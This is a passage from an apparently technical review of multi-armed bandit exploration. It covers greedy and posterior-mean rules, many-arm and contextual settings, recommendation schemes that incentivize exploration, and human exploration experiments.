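| Price | Steep curve | Flat curve | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.544 | 0.448 | 0.496 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1.3 | 0.299 | 0.533 | 0.416 |

This problem has no decoy, since a price of 1 isn't the best under either curve and the other two prices reveal which curve is correct. The theorem implies that the least-squares rule succeeds. The rule always charges 0.8 or 1.3, so it keeps learning.

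A Bayesian seller who thinks the two curves equally likely charges the first customer 1, because 0.500 is the highest average. The result carries no information about which curve is correct, so the seller charges every later customer 1 as well. This loses 0.044 per customer under the steep curve and 0.033 under the flat one. Charging 0.8 instead would give up an expected 0.004 per customer and would eventually reveal the correct curve.

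The posterior-mean rule can therefore fail even without a decoy. The paper argues that self-identifiable problems are easy for any reasonable algorithm, but its definition of "reasonable" excludes the Bayesian seller. A reasonable algorithm must stop choosing an arm once it has determined the arm's mean reward and can tell that the arm is suboptimal. The Bayesian seller knows from the beginning the mean reward of charging 1 and that this price is suboptimal, but still charges it.

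The paper proves nothing new about the Bayesian version of the rule, but cites Banihashem and colleagues' theorem, which establishes linear regret when the prior has full support and the arms' prior means aren't all equal. Under such a prior, knowing one arm's mean reward exactly still leaves open whether another arm is better. The two approaches therefore agree when the agent knows of no firm link between the arms. When the agent does know of one, as the seller does, the posterior-mean rule's success also depends on which arms look like good compromises while the agent is still unsure.

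## When many arms or varied circumstances do the exploring

An agent that never explores on purpose can still come across what it needs to know. In a city with hundreds of food stalls, the worker can wrongly give up on most of the good ones and still end up at another that is nearly as good. If the stalls keep changing their menus, she may try places she would otherwise avoid. Researchers call both effects free exploration. Having many good arms helps the sample-mean rule but does little for the posterior-mean rule, while changing circumstances can help both.

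### Many good arms

Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, study k arms whose mean rewards all come from the same prior. They assume that roughly a fraction ε of the arms have mean rewards within ε of the maximum, 1, as under a uniform prior. The agent tries every arm once and then follows the sample-mean rule.

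Suppose the worker has 400 lunches ahead of her and 20 new stalls to choose from, with shares drawn from the uniform distribution. After one lunch at each, every stall's average is 0 or 1. She picks a stall with an average of 1 and stays until its first bad lunch, then moves to another stall that still has a perfect record. By the time no perfect records are left, each stall has served her exactly one bad lunch, so she eats 20 bad lunches in this phase, however long it lasts.

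She then returns to the stall with the longest initial run of good lunches. The probability that a stall starts with at least j good lunches is 1/(j+1), so among 20 stalls the longest run is 28 or more about half the time. A stall with 28 good lunches followed by a bad one has an expected share of good lunches of 29/31, or about 94%.

In general, testing k arms this way adds about k to the regret, and the arm the agent settles on is about 1/k short of perfect, which adds about T/k over T rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total for 400 lunches is 85 with 5 stalls, 40 with 20 stalls and 104 with 100 stalls. The total is lowest when k = √T, and Bayati and colleagues prove that regret is then of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for rewards of 0 and 1.

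When there are many more than √T arms, no rule can keep regret below the order of √T. If the agent tries √T arms or more, it loses a fixed amount on average for each one, which adds up to at least the order of √T. If it tries fewer, it will often miss every arm within about 1/√T of the best, and losing 1/√T in each of T rounds also adds up to √T. An agent with too many arms should therefore pick a random subset and ignore the rest. A standard UCB rule tries every arm, so its regret grows at least in proportion to k.

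### Why the type of reward matters

For this to work, at least one nearly perfect arm must avoid a bad start. Bayati and colleagues look for an arm with a mean reward of at least 1 − δ whose observed average never falls below 1 − 2δ. When rewards are 0 or 1, a nearly perfect arm almost always succeeds, so its results hardly vary. Its average stays at or above 1 − 2δ with probability at least 0.2, however small δ is. Normally distributed noise is equally large for good and bad arms, and the probability they can guarantee shrinks in proportion to δ.

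About k·δ arms are within δ of perfect. Multiplying this number by the probability that such an arm's average stays high gives the expected number of suitable arms, which must be at least of order log T. This limits how small δ can be, and the agent loses about δ per round. The table gives the resulting upper bounds on regret, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Rewards | Probability that a good arm's average holds up | Regret with k arms | Best k | Regret at best k | The same for T = 1,000,000 |
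|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | constant | k + T/k | T^(1/2) | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| Normal and similar | proportional to δ | k + T/k^(1/2) | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Any with noise no wilder than normal | proportional to δ² | k + T/k^(1/3) | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) | 32,000 |

The lowest possible regret also depends on the prior. It rises from order √T to order T^(2/3) if only a fraction of about ε² of the arms are within ε of perfect. With rewards of 0 and 1, the sample-mean rule still achieves order T^(2/3) if it uses the right number of arms.

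For normal rewards, the guarantee is worse than the √T that a UCB rule achieves on a random subset of √T arms, but the sample-mean rule did better in simulations. Bayati and colleagues ran 100 simulated problems of 20,000 rounds for each combination of prior, reward type and number of arms. The table shows their results for the uniform prior, with each rule's average regret divided by that of the sample-mean rule on a random subset.

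| Rule | Normal, 1,000 arms | Normal, 3,000 arms | 0 or 1, 1,000 arms | 0 or 1, 3,000 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 6.74 | 7.51 | 17.47 | 26.85 |
| UCB on a subset | 3.79 | 3.63 | 6.74 | 7.56 |
| Thompson sampling | 3.61 | 4.81 | 3.61 | 10.93 |
| Thompson sampling on a subset | 1.61 | 1.55 | 1.14 | 1.53 |
| Sample mean | 1.20 | 2.68 | 3.22 | 9.29 |
| Sample mean on a subset | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

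The sample-mean rule does much worse with all 3,000 arms than with a subset, partly because trying every arm once already loses about 1,500 in reward. The comparison with Thompson sampling is fairer when rewards are 0 or 1, because Thompson sampling used the correct prior in that case. For normally distributed rewards, the researchers gave it a prior that was wrong and too narrow.

### Short horizons

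Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, remove the assumption that the mean rewards come from a prior. They prove that for any ε > 0, the regret of the sample-mean rule with K arms is at most

T · e^(−N·ε²/2) + 3εT + 6K/ε + (the sum of all the arms' gaps to the best arm),

where N is the number of arms within ε of the best. The first term covers the cases in which the agent underrates all N of these arms at some point. This becomes unlikely as N grows, but if N is 1 the term is at least 0.6·T and the bound is useless.

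Having many arms doesn't help if only one is good. With one arm at 0.9 and 999 at 0.6, the sample-mean rule abandons the best arm forever if its first trial fails. This happens 10% of the time, and the agent then loses at least 0.3 per round.

When there are enough good arms, the rule can stay ahead for a long time even though its regret eventually grows faster than its competitors'. Jedor and colleagues tested it on three problems in which the arms are points between 0 and 1 and the mean reward is an unknown function of the point. After 100,000 rounds, it had the lowest regret on all three. Its regret was rising more steeply than one competitor's, but the rule had settled on a nearly best point much earlier.

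They also compared proven limits on regret for a function of known smoothness, and the sample-mean rule's limit was lower than the competitor's until about round 12,000. In another test, they used 2,000 arms, of which 64 succeeded 90% of the time and the rest between 10% and 50%. Over 5,000 rounds, the sample-mean rule, applied to a random subset of the arms, beat the other algorithms, including its closest competitor, which also used a subset. But for arms with rewards of 0 or 1 and uniformly distributed means, an algorithm designed for that case did better over 10,000 rounds.

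### The same arms under the posterior-mean rule

Bayati and colleagues average regret over a prior, but the agent in their theorems doesn't use one. Their result doesn't carry over to posterior means, even when the agent's prior is correct. Suppose the worker has a practically unlimited number of stalls to choose from and a uniform prior for each. A stall she hasn't tried has a prior mean of 1/2, so she stays at her current stall as long as its posterior mean is above 1/2. For a stall with share μ above 1/2, the probability that she never leaves is 2μ − 1. Averaged over the prior, she stays forever at one stall in four, and the average share of those stalls is 5/6.

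She therefore settles after trying about four stalls and loses about 1/6 of a good lunch per day compared with the best stalls in the city. Over 10,000 rounds the loss is about 1,700, while the rough formula k + T/k gives a loss of 200 for the sample-mean rule with 100 arms. More stalls wouldn't help her, because she would never visit them. Overman and Bayati's simulations with a uniform prior show the same problem.

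The forced first trial of every arm explains only part of the difference. Suppose the worker also eats once at every stall before she starts to choose. Each stall that served a good lunch then has a posterior mean of 2/3, and she leaves her current stall only when its mean falls to that level. For a stall with share μ above 2/3, the probability that she stays forever is now 3μ − 2. The stall where she settles has an average share of about 0.90, so she still loses 0.10 per day.

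Under the sample-mean rule, those untested stalls have an index of 1, the highest possible value. One good lunch is weak evidence that a stall is perfect, so the index is far too high for most of them, but it leads her to test them all. A correct prior removes this overestimate, so she no longer has a reason to keep looking.

### Features that change

So far each arm has had a fixed mean reward. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information, called the context, before each choice, and the best arm can change with it. In the linear version that Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020), in *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*, study, each arm a has a list of d observed features in round t, written x(a,t). The expected reward is

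θ₁·x₁(a,t) + θ₂·x₂(a,t) + … + θ_d·x_d(a,t),

where the weights θ are unknown and the same for every arm. The posterior-mean rule replaces each weight with its posterior mean and chooses the arm with the highest total. Regret compares this choice with the best arm for that round's features.

Suppose the worker now scores her lunches, and each dish has two features, portion size and spiciness. The true weights are 0.5 for size and 0.8 for spice. She knows the size weight but believes the spice weight is about 0.3. If A always serves a large plain dish (1, 0) and B a small spicy one (0, 1), she expects 0.5 from A and 0.3 from B, so she eats at A. She learns nothing about the spice weight from a plain dish, so she keeps going back to A and scores 0.3 less each day than she would at B.

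Changing menus can correct her belief in two ways. On a day when A's portion is only 0.4, she expects 0.2 there and goes to B, where she learns how much she likes spice. On a day when A adds a little spice, so that its features are (1, 0.2), she still goes to A, but her score for the dish is evidence about the weight on spice, so she learns about B without visiting it.

Small variations are enough, although learning from them is slow. If the spice in A's dishes has a standard deviation of σ and the noise in her scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, then after n lunches at A her estimate of the weight on spice has a standard error of about 0.5/(σ√n). Reducing this error to 0.1 takes 2,500 lunches if σ = 0.1 and 10,000 if σ = 0.05.

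Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, turn this idea into a theorem. In each round, an adversary who knows the whole history picks the features, and every feature of every arm then receives independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The agent estimates the weights by least squares, without a prior, and picks the arm with the highest predicted reward. It needs no initial data, and with high probability its regret is at most of order √(Td)/σ², ignoring logarithmic factors.

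The hard part of the proof is that the agent doesn't see a random sample of the features. It tends to choose an arm when the noise has made that arm look better, so the features of the arms it chooses vary less than those on offer. Kannan and colleagues show that enough variation remains in every direction, with a variance of at least order σ²/log T. *Structured Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) extends the approach to weights with a known structure and proves that a greedy rule still has sublinear regret there.

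### The posterior-mean rule with changing features

Raghavan and colleagues analyse the posterior-mean rule itself. In their model, the weights come from the agent's prior and the features come from a fixed distribution plus normal noise. The agent updates its beliefs only after each batch of Y rounds. They prove that if any other algorithm has Bayesian regret R(T) on such a problem, the posterior-mean rule has Bayesian regret of at most

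Y · R(T/Y), plus a term that shrinks to zero as T grows.

The batch length Y must be at least of order 1/ρ², times logarithmic factors, where ρ measures the size of the noise. If the other algorithm's regret is √T, the bound becomes √(YT). For a million rounds and Y = 100, the bound is 10,000 instead of 1,000, but it grows at the same rate as T increases.

The proof shows that the agent's data could replace the data of any other algorithm. Suppose another algorithm would have tried a dish with features (½, ½), while the worker has eaten one dish with features (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). The average of her two scores has the same expected value as a score for the (½, ½) dish but half the noise variance, so adding random noise makes it statistically identical to a real score.

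If the features vary enough, each batch contains enough data to imitate a trial of any dish in this way. So after t rounds, the agent has at least as much information as the other algorithm would have after t/Y rounds. The posterior-mean rule makes the best immediate choice given that information, so on average the agent's next choice is at least as good as the one the other algorithm would make after t/Y rounds.

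How low regret can be depends on whether the arms' features vary separately. If the same noise is added to both arms, the difference between their expected rewards doesn't change, and on some problems every algorithm has regret of at least about √T. If the noise is independent across arms, Raghavan and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret of order T^(1/3) for a fixed number of arms and a normal prior whose mean is far enough from zero. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 after a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T.

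### When changing features are not enough

These guarantees require that the arms share the same weights, that the features vary in every direction, and that rewards are linear in the features.

Suppose first that each stall has its own weight on portion size, so the worker learns nothing about B by eating at A. She estimates the weights as 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, although B's true weight is 0.8. If both portions vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the chance that B looks better than A on any given day is about 3 in a trillion, so she will almost never go there. Kannan and colleagues prove that with separate weights, the least-squares rule can have linear regret unless it starts with enough observations of each arm. The number needed doesn't depend on T, but it grows as the noise or the weights get smaller.

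*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2021) proves logarithmic regret for arms with separate weights. Raghavan and colleagues explain that this result relies on a much stronger assumption about diversity, under which each arm is better than any other in a constant fraction of rounds. That would be true if the worker preferred B's soup on cold days and A's salad on hot ones, but not if B were better every day. The results for shared weights do cover the case where B is always better.

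Features can also vary a lot without varying in the direction the agent needs to learn about. If A's portions range from 0.7 to 1 but its food never contains spice, the worker always expects at least 0.35 from A and 0.3 from B, so she always chooses A and never learns her true weight on spice. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* proves that the least-squares rule can fail for this reason when one arm always has the same single feature and no other arm ever has it.

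The same 2025 paper also shows that the least-squares rule can have logarithmic regret even if the noise isn't normally distributed. For a finite list of possible weights, each arm's features need only take a few different values, as long as those values cover every direction and vary independently across arms. This result doesn't cover the posterior-mean rule.

Linearity matters because it lets the agent learn about large amounts of a feature from small ones. Suppose a little spice slightly spoils a dish, while a lot makes it excellent. The worker notices that adding 0.1 of spice at A lowers her score by 0.02, concludes that the weight on spice is −0.2, and avoids B. A more careful agent that assumed only that similar dishes have similar scores would learn almost nothing about B from A's dishes. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* shows that under this weaker assumption, almost every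 problem has a decoy, however varied the contexts are.

### How often the conditions hold in practice

Many arms can partly make up for a lack of varied features. Bayati and colleagues took features from a dataset of 20,000 letters, reduced them to two or six per round, and drew random weights for each arm. They ran the sample-mean approach, with a separate regression for each arm, for 8,000 rounds on 50 versions of the problem. With two features, its average regret was much higher with 8 arms than with 300. When the agent wrongly dropped one of the 300 arms, another with similar weights was probably still in use.

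Jedor and colleagues doubt that contexts are diverse enough in many practical problems. But they cite a large benchmark by Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, in which a greedy algorithm came second overall, extremely close to the winner. An algorithm can rank high overall and still fail on some datasets. Similarly, the posterior-mean rule did well on average in Villar and colleagues' simulated trials, but some of those trials went badly. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* describes the results of large-scale experiments as mixed, with some settings confirming the need to explore.

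## Many agents who each choose once, and how they can be led to explore

Unless agents' circumstances vary or there are plenty of good arms, exploration requires somebody to choose an arm that looks worse. Even a temp who plans for one week has some reason to do so, but the customers in Banihashem and colleagues' review model buy only once, so they can't use what they learn in a later purchase.

Suppose each visitor to a town eats at one restaurant, once, and posts a score between 0 and 1. Every visitor would give a restaurant the same score, so one visit reveals it. In an example from *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026), restaurant A's score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, while B's is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The first visitor goes to A, which has the higher expected score. If A scores 0.5,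 every later visitor goes there too, because B's expected score is only 0.4.

A visitor who tried B instead would give up 0.1 on average. But with probability 0.4 she would find that B is perfect, which would raise every later visitor's score by 0.5. The expected gain is therefore 0.2 per later visitor, or 200 in total if 1,000 visitors are still to come.

Each visitor could do this calculation correctly and still go to A, because the 200 goes to other people. Averaged over all the scores A might have, the loss is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.072 per visitor, for as long as visitors keep coming.

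### Herding and free-riding

Herding can also lead a crowd to the worse option, but for a different reason. In the 1992 models of Banerjee and of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, each person has a private hint about which option is better. She sees what earlier people chose, but not their hints or how their choices turned out.

Suppose each hint is right two times in three, and people follow their own hint when the evidence is tied. If the first two people choose A, the third can infer that both their hints favoured A, so she chooses A even if her own hint favours B. Her choice then reveals nothing about her hint, and everyone after her is in the same position. The first two hints are both wrong with probability 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9. If they disagree, the process starts again with the next two people, so the crowd settles on the worse option one time in five.

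Pooling the hints would solve this problem. Banihashem and colleagues point out that a planner who knew all the hints would only need to exploit. Pooling would not help in the review model, because people there already share everything they know, and the missing information concerns a product that nobody has bought.

Free-riding arises when agents stay and watch each other's results, as in the model of strategic experimentation that Bolton and Harris published in 1999. Suppose two office workers each have two lunches left. Their usual stall serves good lunches 54% of the time, and they have a uniform prior over a new stall's rate. Either worker alone would try the new stall, giving up an expected 0.04 good lunches on the first day to gain about 0.063 on the second. But if one goes and reports back, the other gets the same 0.063 gain without giving up the 0.04, and a second trial that day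 would add less than 0.007, so each would rather the other went. A customer who buys only once has no reason to free-ride, because she can't use any later result.

### Networks of learners

Bala and Goyal (1998) studied long-lived agents who follow the posterior-mean rule but see only their neighbours' choices and results. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2010), in *Wisdom of Crowds vs. Groupthink*, summarise the finding that some networks, but not all, lead the whole community to the best option, which an agent of this kind would not reliably find alone.

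A network can help, as this example shows. Everyone knows that half of stall A's lunches are good. Stall B's share is either 60% or 40%, and a worker who believes it is 60% with probability 0.6 starts at B. She leaves once her bad lunches there outnumber her good ones. If B's share really is 60%, this happens with probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. But if ten such workers see only their own results at first, the probability that all ten leave is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. A worker who never leaves keeps producing evidence, which eventually brings her neighbours back to B, and then their neighbours. If everyone watches the same few workers instead, one run of bad luck can lead the whole community to abandon B.

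This works only if somebody starts out preferring B. If every worker put the probability at 0.4, they would all eat at A and learn nothing about B. Bala and Goyal's positive result therefore depends on beliefs as well as links, because enough agents across the network must favour the best option at the start. Banihashem and colleagues call the assumptions about beliefs strong, and note that the same assumptions would essentially make the posterior-mean rule work in the review model too.

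A learning rule that works alone can also fail in a group. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues describe a learner that picks each option with probability proportional to the total reward it has seen from that option. Alone, the learner finds the best option in the long run. In a group, it also counts its neighbours' rewards, so a neighbour who always picks the worse option keeps adding to that option's total.

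### Recommending without showing the record

If a review site shows customers everything it knows, each one picks the option with the highest posterior mean. Showing them nothing does no better, since every customer then follows the prior and picks A. *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) studies a planner that discloses only part of what it knows.

The platform can keep the reviews private and just recommend a restaurant. If customers have no other source of information, the platform gains nothing from sending longer messages, because customers who would choose B after each of several messages would also choose B if they knew only that the platform had sent one of them.

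Chakarov and colleagues adapt Kremer and colleagues' scheme to the two restaurants. The first visitor goes to A. The platform recommends B to the second visitor if A scored below 0.799, and A otherwise. If the platform recommends B, she can infer only that A scored below 0.799. A's expected score is then 0.3995, just below B's 0.4, so she goes to B. If A scored 0.7, for example, she still goes to B, but she would have chosen A if she had seen the review.

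The platform sends the third visitor to B if the second one went to A, or if B scored 1. This visitor can't tell which happened, but on average B is better for her by 0.18. After her visit, both restaurants have been tried, and every later visitor gets the better one. Total regret is about 0.51, however many visitors come. With open reviews, total regret passes 0.51 at the fifth visitor and keeps growing.

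How often a platform can get visitors to explore depends on when it sends them to B. Suppose B had only a 10% chance of a perfect score. The platform could then recommend B whenever A scored below 0.2, which is about 20% of the time. Chakarov and colleagues also analyze a scheme that recommends B whenever A scored below 0.1, and otherwise at random with probability p. The recommendations made when A scored below 0.1 contribute an average gain of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and the random ones a loss of 0.9 × 0.45 × p, so visitors comply only if p is at most 1/81. The second visitor then tries B only about 11% of the time. This scheme explores less because its random recommendations send people away from an excellent A as often as from a mediocre one.

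### Hiding trials among honest recommendations

When rewards vary from visit to visit, one trial settles little, and the platform has to keep exploring. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, give a simple scheme for two arms, where arm 1 has the higher prior mean:

1. Recommend arm 1 to the first K customers, with K at least L.
2. Use their results to work out which arm now has the higher posterior mean. That arm is the honest recommendation.
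3. Divide later customers into groups of L. In each group, recommend arm 2 to one customer picked at random, and give the others the honest recommendation.

A customer who receives a recommendation for arm 2 doesn't know whether it is honest or a trial. She should follow it if her expected gain from the honest cases outweighs her expected loss from the trials.

Let D be arm 2's posterior mean minus arm 1's after the first K results, and let G be the average of D with every negative value replaced by zero. Because posterior means are martingales, D averages −g, where g is the prior gap. The negative values must therefore contribute −(G + g) to that average. When D is positive, the platform always recommends arm 2 to her, and otherwise it does so with probability 1/L. She follows the recommendation if

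G − (G + g)/L ≥ 0, or L ≥ 1 + g/G.

For the two stalls with priors Beta(2, 1) and Beta(1, 1), g = 1/6. If K = 7, stall B has the higher posterior mean when at most two of the first seven lunches at A are good. This happens with probability 1/6, and B's posterior mean is then higher by 1/6 on average, so G = 1/36 and L = 7.

With groups of seven, a recommendation for B is honest in 7 cases out of 12. B is better by 1/6 on average in those cases and worse by 7/30 in the other 5. The expected gain and loss cancel exactly, so the customer is indifferent. With groups of eight, she would strictly prefer to comply. A customer who receives a recommendation for A also strictly prefers to comply. A is better on average overall and no better than B when the platform recommends B, so it must be better when the platform recommends A.

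Collecting 100 results from B this way takes 800 customers, including 100 at the start who all go to A. Mansour and colleagues prove that the platform can then let any bandit algorithm choose the arms for the hidden trials. The resulting Bayesian regret is at most a constant times the algorithm's own, where the constant depends on the prior.

The scheme fails if G is zero, because the platform then has no honest reason to recommend arm 2. If everyone knows that the usual stall serves good lunches 51% of the time, nothing that happens there can make a new stall with a uniform prior look better. Slivkins (2021) proves in *Exploration and Persuasion* that no recommendation scheme ever gets arm 2 tried in such cases, at least if indifferent customers choose arm 1.

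### Strong beliefs and Thompson sampling

G can also be positive but tiny. Even with unlimited results from A, the groups need at least 5 customers if A's prior is Beta(2, 1), 153 if it is Beta(20, 10), and about 13 billion if it is Beta(200, 100). All three priors have mean 2/3, but a stronger prior makes it less likely that A's true share is below one half.

*The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (Sellke and Slivkins, 2020) gives a much faster scheme for one familiar arm and one new one, in which the probability of a trial grows exponentially. At first the platform can have customers try B with only a very small probability. But later customers know that the platform would recommend B if an earlier trial had gone well. This gives them another reason to follow the recommendation, so the platform can raise the probability of a trial by a constant factor in each phase. If that factor were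 1.1, the probability would climb from one in ten billion to near certainty in about 240 phases. When customers hold strong beliefs about both arms, however, the wait under any scheme grows exponentially with the strength of those beliefs.

After the early trials, the platform can switch to an ordinary algorithm. Sellke and Slivkins prove that customers will follow Thompson sampling's recommendations once the platform has enough results from every arm, and that the number needed doesn't depend on how many customers are still to come. If all prior means are equal, the platform needs no early results.

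The two-stall example shows why some data is necessary. With no results, Thompson sampling recommends B one time in three whatever the truth is, so the recommendation carries no information, and a customer who follows it to B expects 1/6 fewer good lunches than at A. With one result from each stall, B is still worse than A by 0.042 on average when Thompson sampling recommends it. With two from each, B is better by 0.025, and Sellke and Slivkins' proof implies that more data can't reverse this. The hiding scheme collects two results from B within its first 21 customers, so Thompson sampling could take over from the 22nd.

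Their general theorem has a much more conservative requirement, a constant multiple of (log 1/δ)/ε² results per arm. Here δ is the lowest of the arms' probabilities of being best, and ε is the smallest average lead of any arm over any other, counting the lead as zero when the arm is behind. For the two stalls, δ is 1/3 and ε is 1/12, so the requirement is about 158 results per arm times an unspecified constant.

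The platform must fix the date of the switch in advance. If it switched as soon as it had enough data, customers could infer from the timing how B had done. The need to persuade customers adds a one-off loss at the start but doesn't multiply Thompson sampling's regret afterwards.

### Paying for trials

The platform can also show customers the full record and pay them to explore, as Frazier, Kempe and colleagues proposed in 2014. The payment only has to cover the difference between the two posterior means. For the 51% stall, where no recommendation would work, a coupon worth 0.01 of a good lunch would be enough. For the stalls with priors Beta(2, 1) and Beta(1, 1), the first trial of B would cost 1/6 of a good lunch. The platform then has to weigh its payments against what later customers gain.

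Sellke and Slivkins suggest that a new restaurant could pay an entry fee to fund its first few visits. For Beta priors of limited strength, this fee would need to grow only with the logarithm of the number of restaurants.

Mansour and colleagues object that payments change who takes part. Discounts attract customers who care about discounts, and paying patients to join a medical trial appeals more to poorer patients, so the results may not apply to everyone else. A discount also can't fully make up for a bad medical outcome.

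### What customers have to accept

Recommendations avoid these problems but require trust. A customer has to believe that the platform follows its announced policy, and she can't check this from one visit. If the platform secretly ran two trials in every group of seven, customers who followed a recommendation for B would each have, on average, about 0.07 fewer good lunches than at A. A company that earns more from one product has a reason to cheat this way.

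Mansour and colleagues see a kind of fairness in the honest version, because no customer expects to do worse by complying than by relying on the prior alone. That is a low standard, since the visitor who goes to B when A has scored 0.7 would have done better if she had seen the reviews. The platform can explore only because she hasn't seen them.

The calculations also assume that the platform knows what customers believe and that customers update by Bayes' rule. Mansour and colleagues relax the first assumption with an algorithm that needs only limited knowledge of the prior and lets customers' priors differ somewhat. The second is harder to relax. Slivkins notes that real customers may dislike risk, resent serving as test subjects, or refuse advice that comes without evidence. In *For the ‘Greater Good’* (2024), Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol propose a recommendation policy that is, in theory,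 robust to several well-documented departures from this ideal.

Leaks are a more basic threat. Suppose half of the visitors to the two restaurants privately learn the full record from friends, and A has scored 0.6. An informed visitor will refuse to go to B whatever the platform recommends. Chakarov and colleagues show that recommendations everyone will follow can no longer produce enough exploration. The platform can still suggest B to one visitor after another until an uninformed one accepts, which takes about two attempts on average. If every visitor sees the record, no message helps, and regret again grows linearly.

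Medical trials may suit the approach better than restaurants do. As far as Mansour and colleagues know, informed consent rules don't require a trial to reveal its results while it is still running. Researchers already try to keep early results from leaking, since patients and doctors who knew them might favour the treatment that was ahead.

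## Whether people and language models choose this way

The recommendation schemes assume that customers always prefer the option with the highest posterior mean. Experiments suggest that people mostly take the option that looks better, but are more willing to try the less familiar one when many choices remain. The number of remaining choices makes no difference to a Bayesian-unbiased agent. Language models vary more than people do. Some get stuck about as often as the sample-mean rule does, and rewording the prompt can make the same model explore or stop exploring.

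### The horizon task

Exploration is hard to detect in an ordinary bandit game. People more often choose the arm that has given higher rewards, so the arm with the lower average is usually also the one they know less about. When someone picks that arm, they could be exploring deliberately or making a mistake.

Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*, addressed this by controlling what players know. In their horizon task, each game has two slot machines that give between 1 and 100 points. Each machine's rewards vary around a fixed mean with a standard deviation of 8. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, so the player sees either two rewards from each machine or one from one machine and three from the other. The player then makes either one free choice or six.

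Players reach the first free choice with the same kind of record whether they have one choice left or six. Given the same record, a Bayesian-unbiased agent chooses the same machine in both versions, but a planner picks the less familiar machine more often when six choices remain.

Comparing short and long games is essential because a prior can produce choices that look like exploration. Suppose a player always picks the machine with the higher posterior mean, and her prior for each machine has a mean of 50 and counts as much as one observation. If one machine has paid 40 on its only trial and the other has averaged 42 over three, the posterior means are (50 + 40)/2 = 45 and (50 + 126)/4 = 44, so she picks the less familiar machine despite its lower average. If the figures are 60 and 58 instead, the posterior means are 55 and 56, so she picks the more familiar machine despite its lower average.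 She would make the same choices with any number of choices left, so she isn't exploring in the first case or avoiding uncertainty in the second.

The standard analysis describes the probability of choosing machine a over machine b by a logistic curve:

P(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ΔR + α·ΔI + B)/η)).

Here ΔR is the difference in average observed reward, and ΔI is +1 if a is the less familiar machine, −1 if it is the more familiar one and 0 if the player has seen both equally often. B is a preference for one side of the screen. The information bonus α is the number of points of average reward the player will give up to choose the less familiar machine, and η measures how noisy the choices are. Under the posterior-mean rule, neither α nor η should depend on the number of choices left.

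*Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pooled 169,376 games by 1,392 people aged 10 to 74. The information bonus was higher in long games than in short ones, by nearly 16 times the standard error of the difference. Players' choices were also noisier in long games, by 15 times the standard error when they had seen the machines equally often and by 12 times when they hadn't.

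The extra noise might be a hidden pattern that the logistic curve is too simple to capture. To check, Luo and colleagues trained several kinds of neural network to predict the first free choice. The networks were right 81% of the time in short games and 73% in long ones, almost the same as the logistic curve. Giving the networks each player's identity raised accuracy in long games only to 76%. The difference between short and long games appeared even in people's first game. Luo and colleagues caution that something they didn't measure, such as boredom or where people were looking, could still explain part of the extra noise.

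The bonus, which produces directed exploration, and the noise, which produces random exploration, seem to come from different processes. Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) used magnetic stimulation to inhibit an area at the front of the brain, which reduced information seeking but left random exploration intact (*A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*). How steeply people discount future rewards is related to directed exploration but not to random exploration, according to *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*.

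### A bonus or a random draw

People's exploration could resemble an upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus for uncertainty, or Thompson sampling, which compares random draws from the beliefs. In 2018 the psychologist Samuel Gershman separated the two with three quantities. V is the difference between the arms' posterior means. Relative uncertainty, RU, is the difference between the standard deviations of the two beliefs, σ₁ − σ₂. Total uncertainty, TU, is √(σ₁² + σ₂²). One can then fit

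P(arm 1) = Φ(w₁·V + w₂·RU + w₃·V/TU),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If people follow posterior means with some constant noise, only w₁ differs from zero. An uncertainty bonus makes w₂ positive. Under Thompson sampling with normal beliefs, the difference between the two draws has mean V and standard deviation TU, so arm 1 wins with probability Φ(V/TU), and only w₃ matters.

Suppose arm 1's posterior mean is higher by V = 2. If both beliefs have a standard deviation of 1, Thompson sampling picks arm 1 about 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 4, it picks arm 1 about 64% of the time. An uncertainty bonus has no effect in either case, because it is the same for both arms. If the means are equal and the standard deviations are 4 for arm 1 and 1 for arm 2, the bonus favours arm 1, while Thompson sampling chooses each arm half the time.

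Gershman's two experiments found both effects, and a mixture of the two rules described people's choices best. Two later studies with 985 people in total also found that V, RU and TU each influenced choices. These findings go beyond the older account, described in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, that people choose options in proportion to their expected values. But some people seek out uncertain options and others avoid them, so a group average near zero can hide both tendencies.

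### Low expectations and imagined changes

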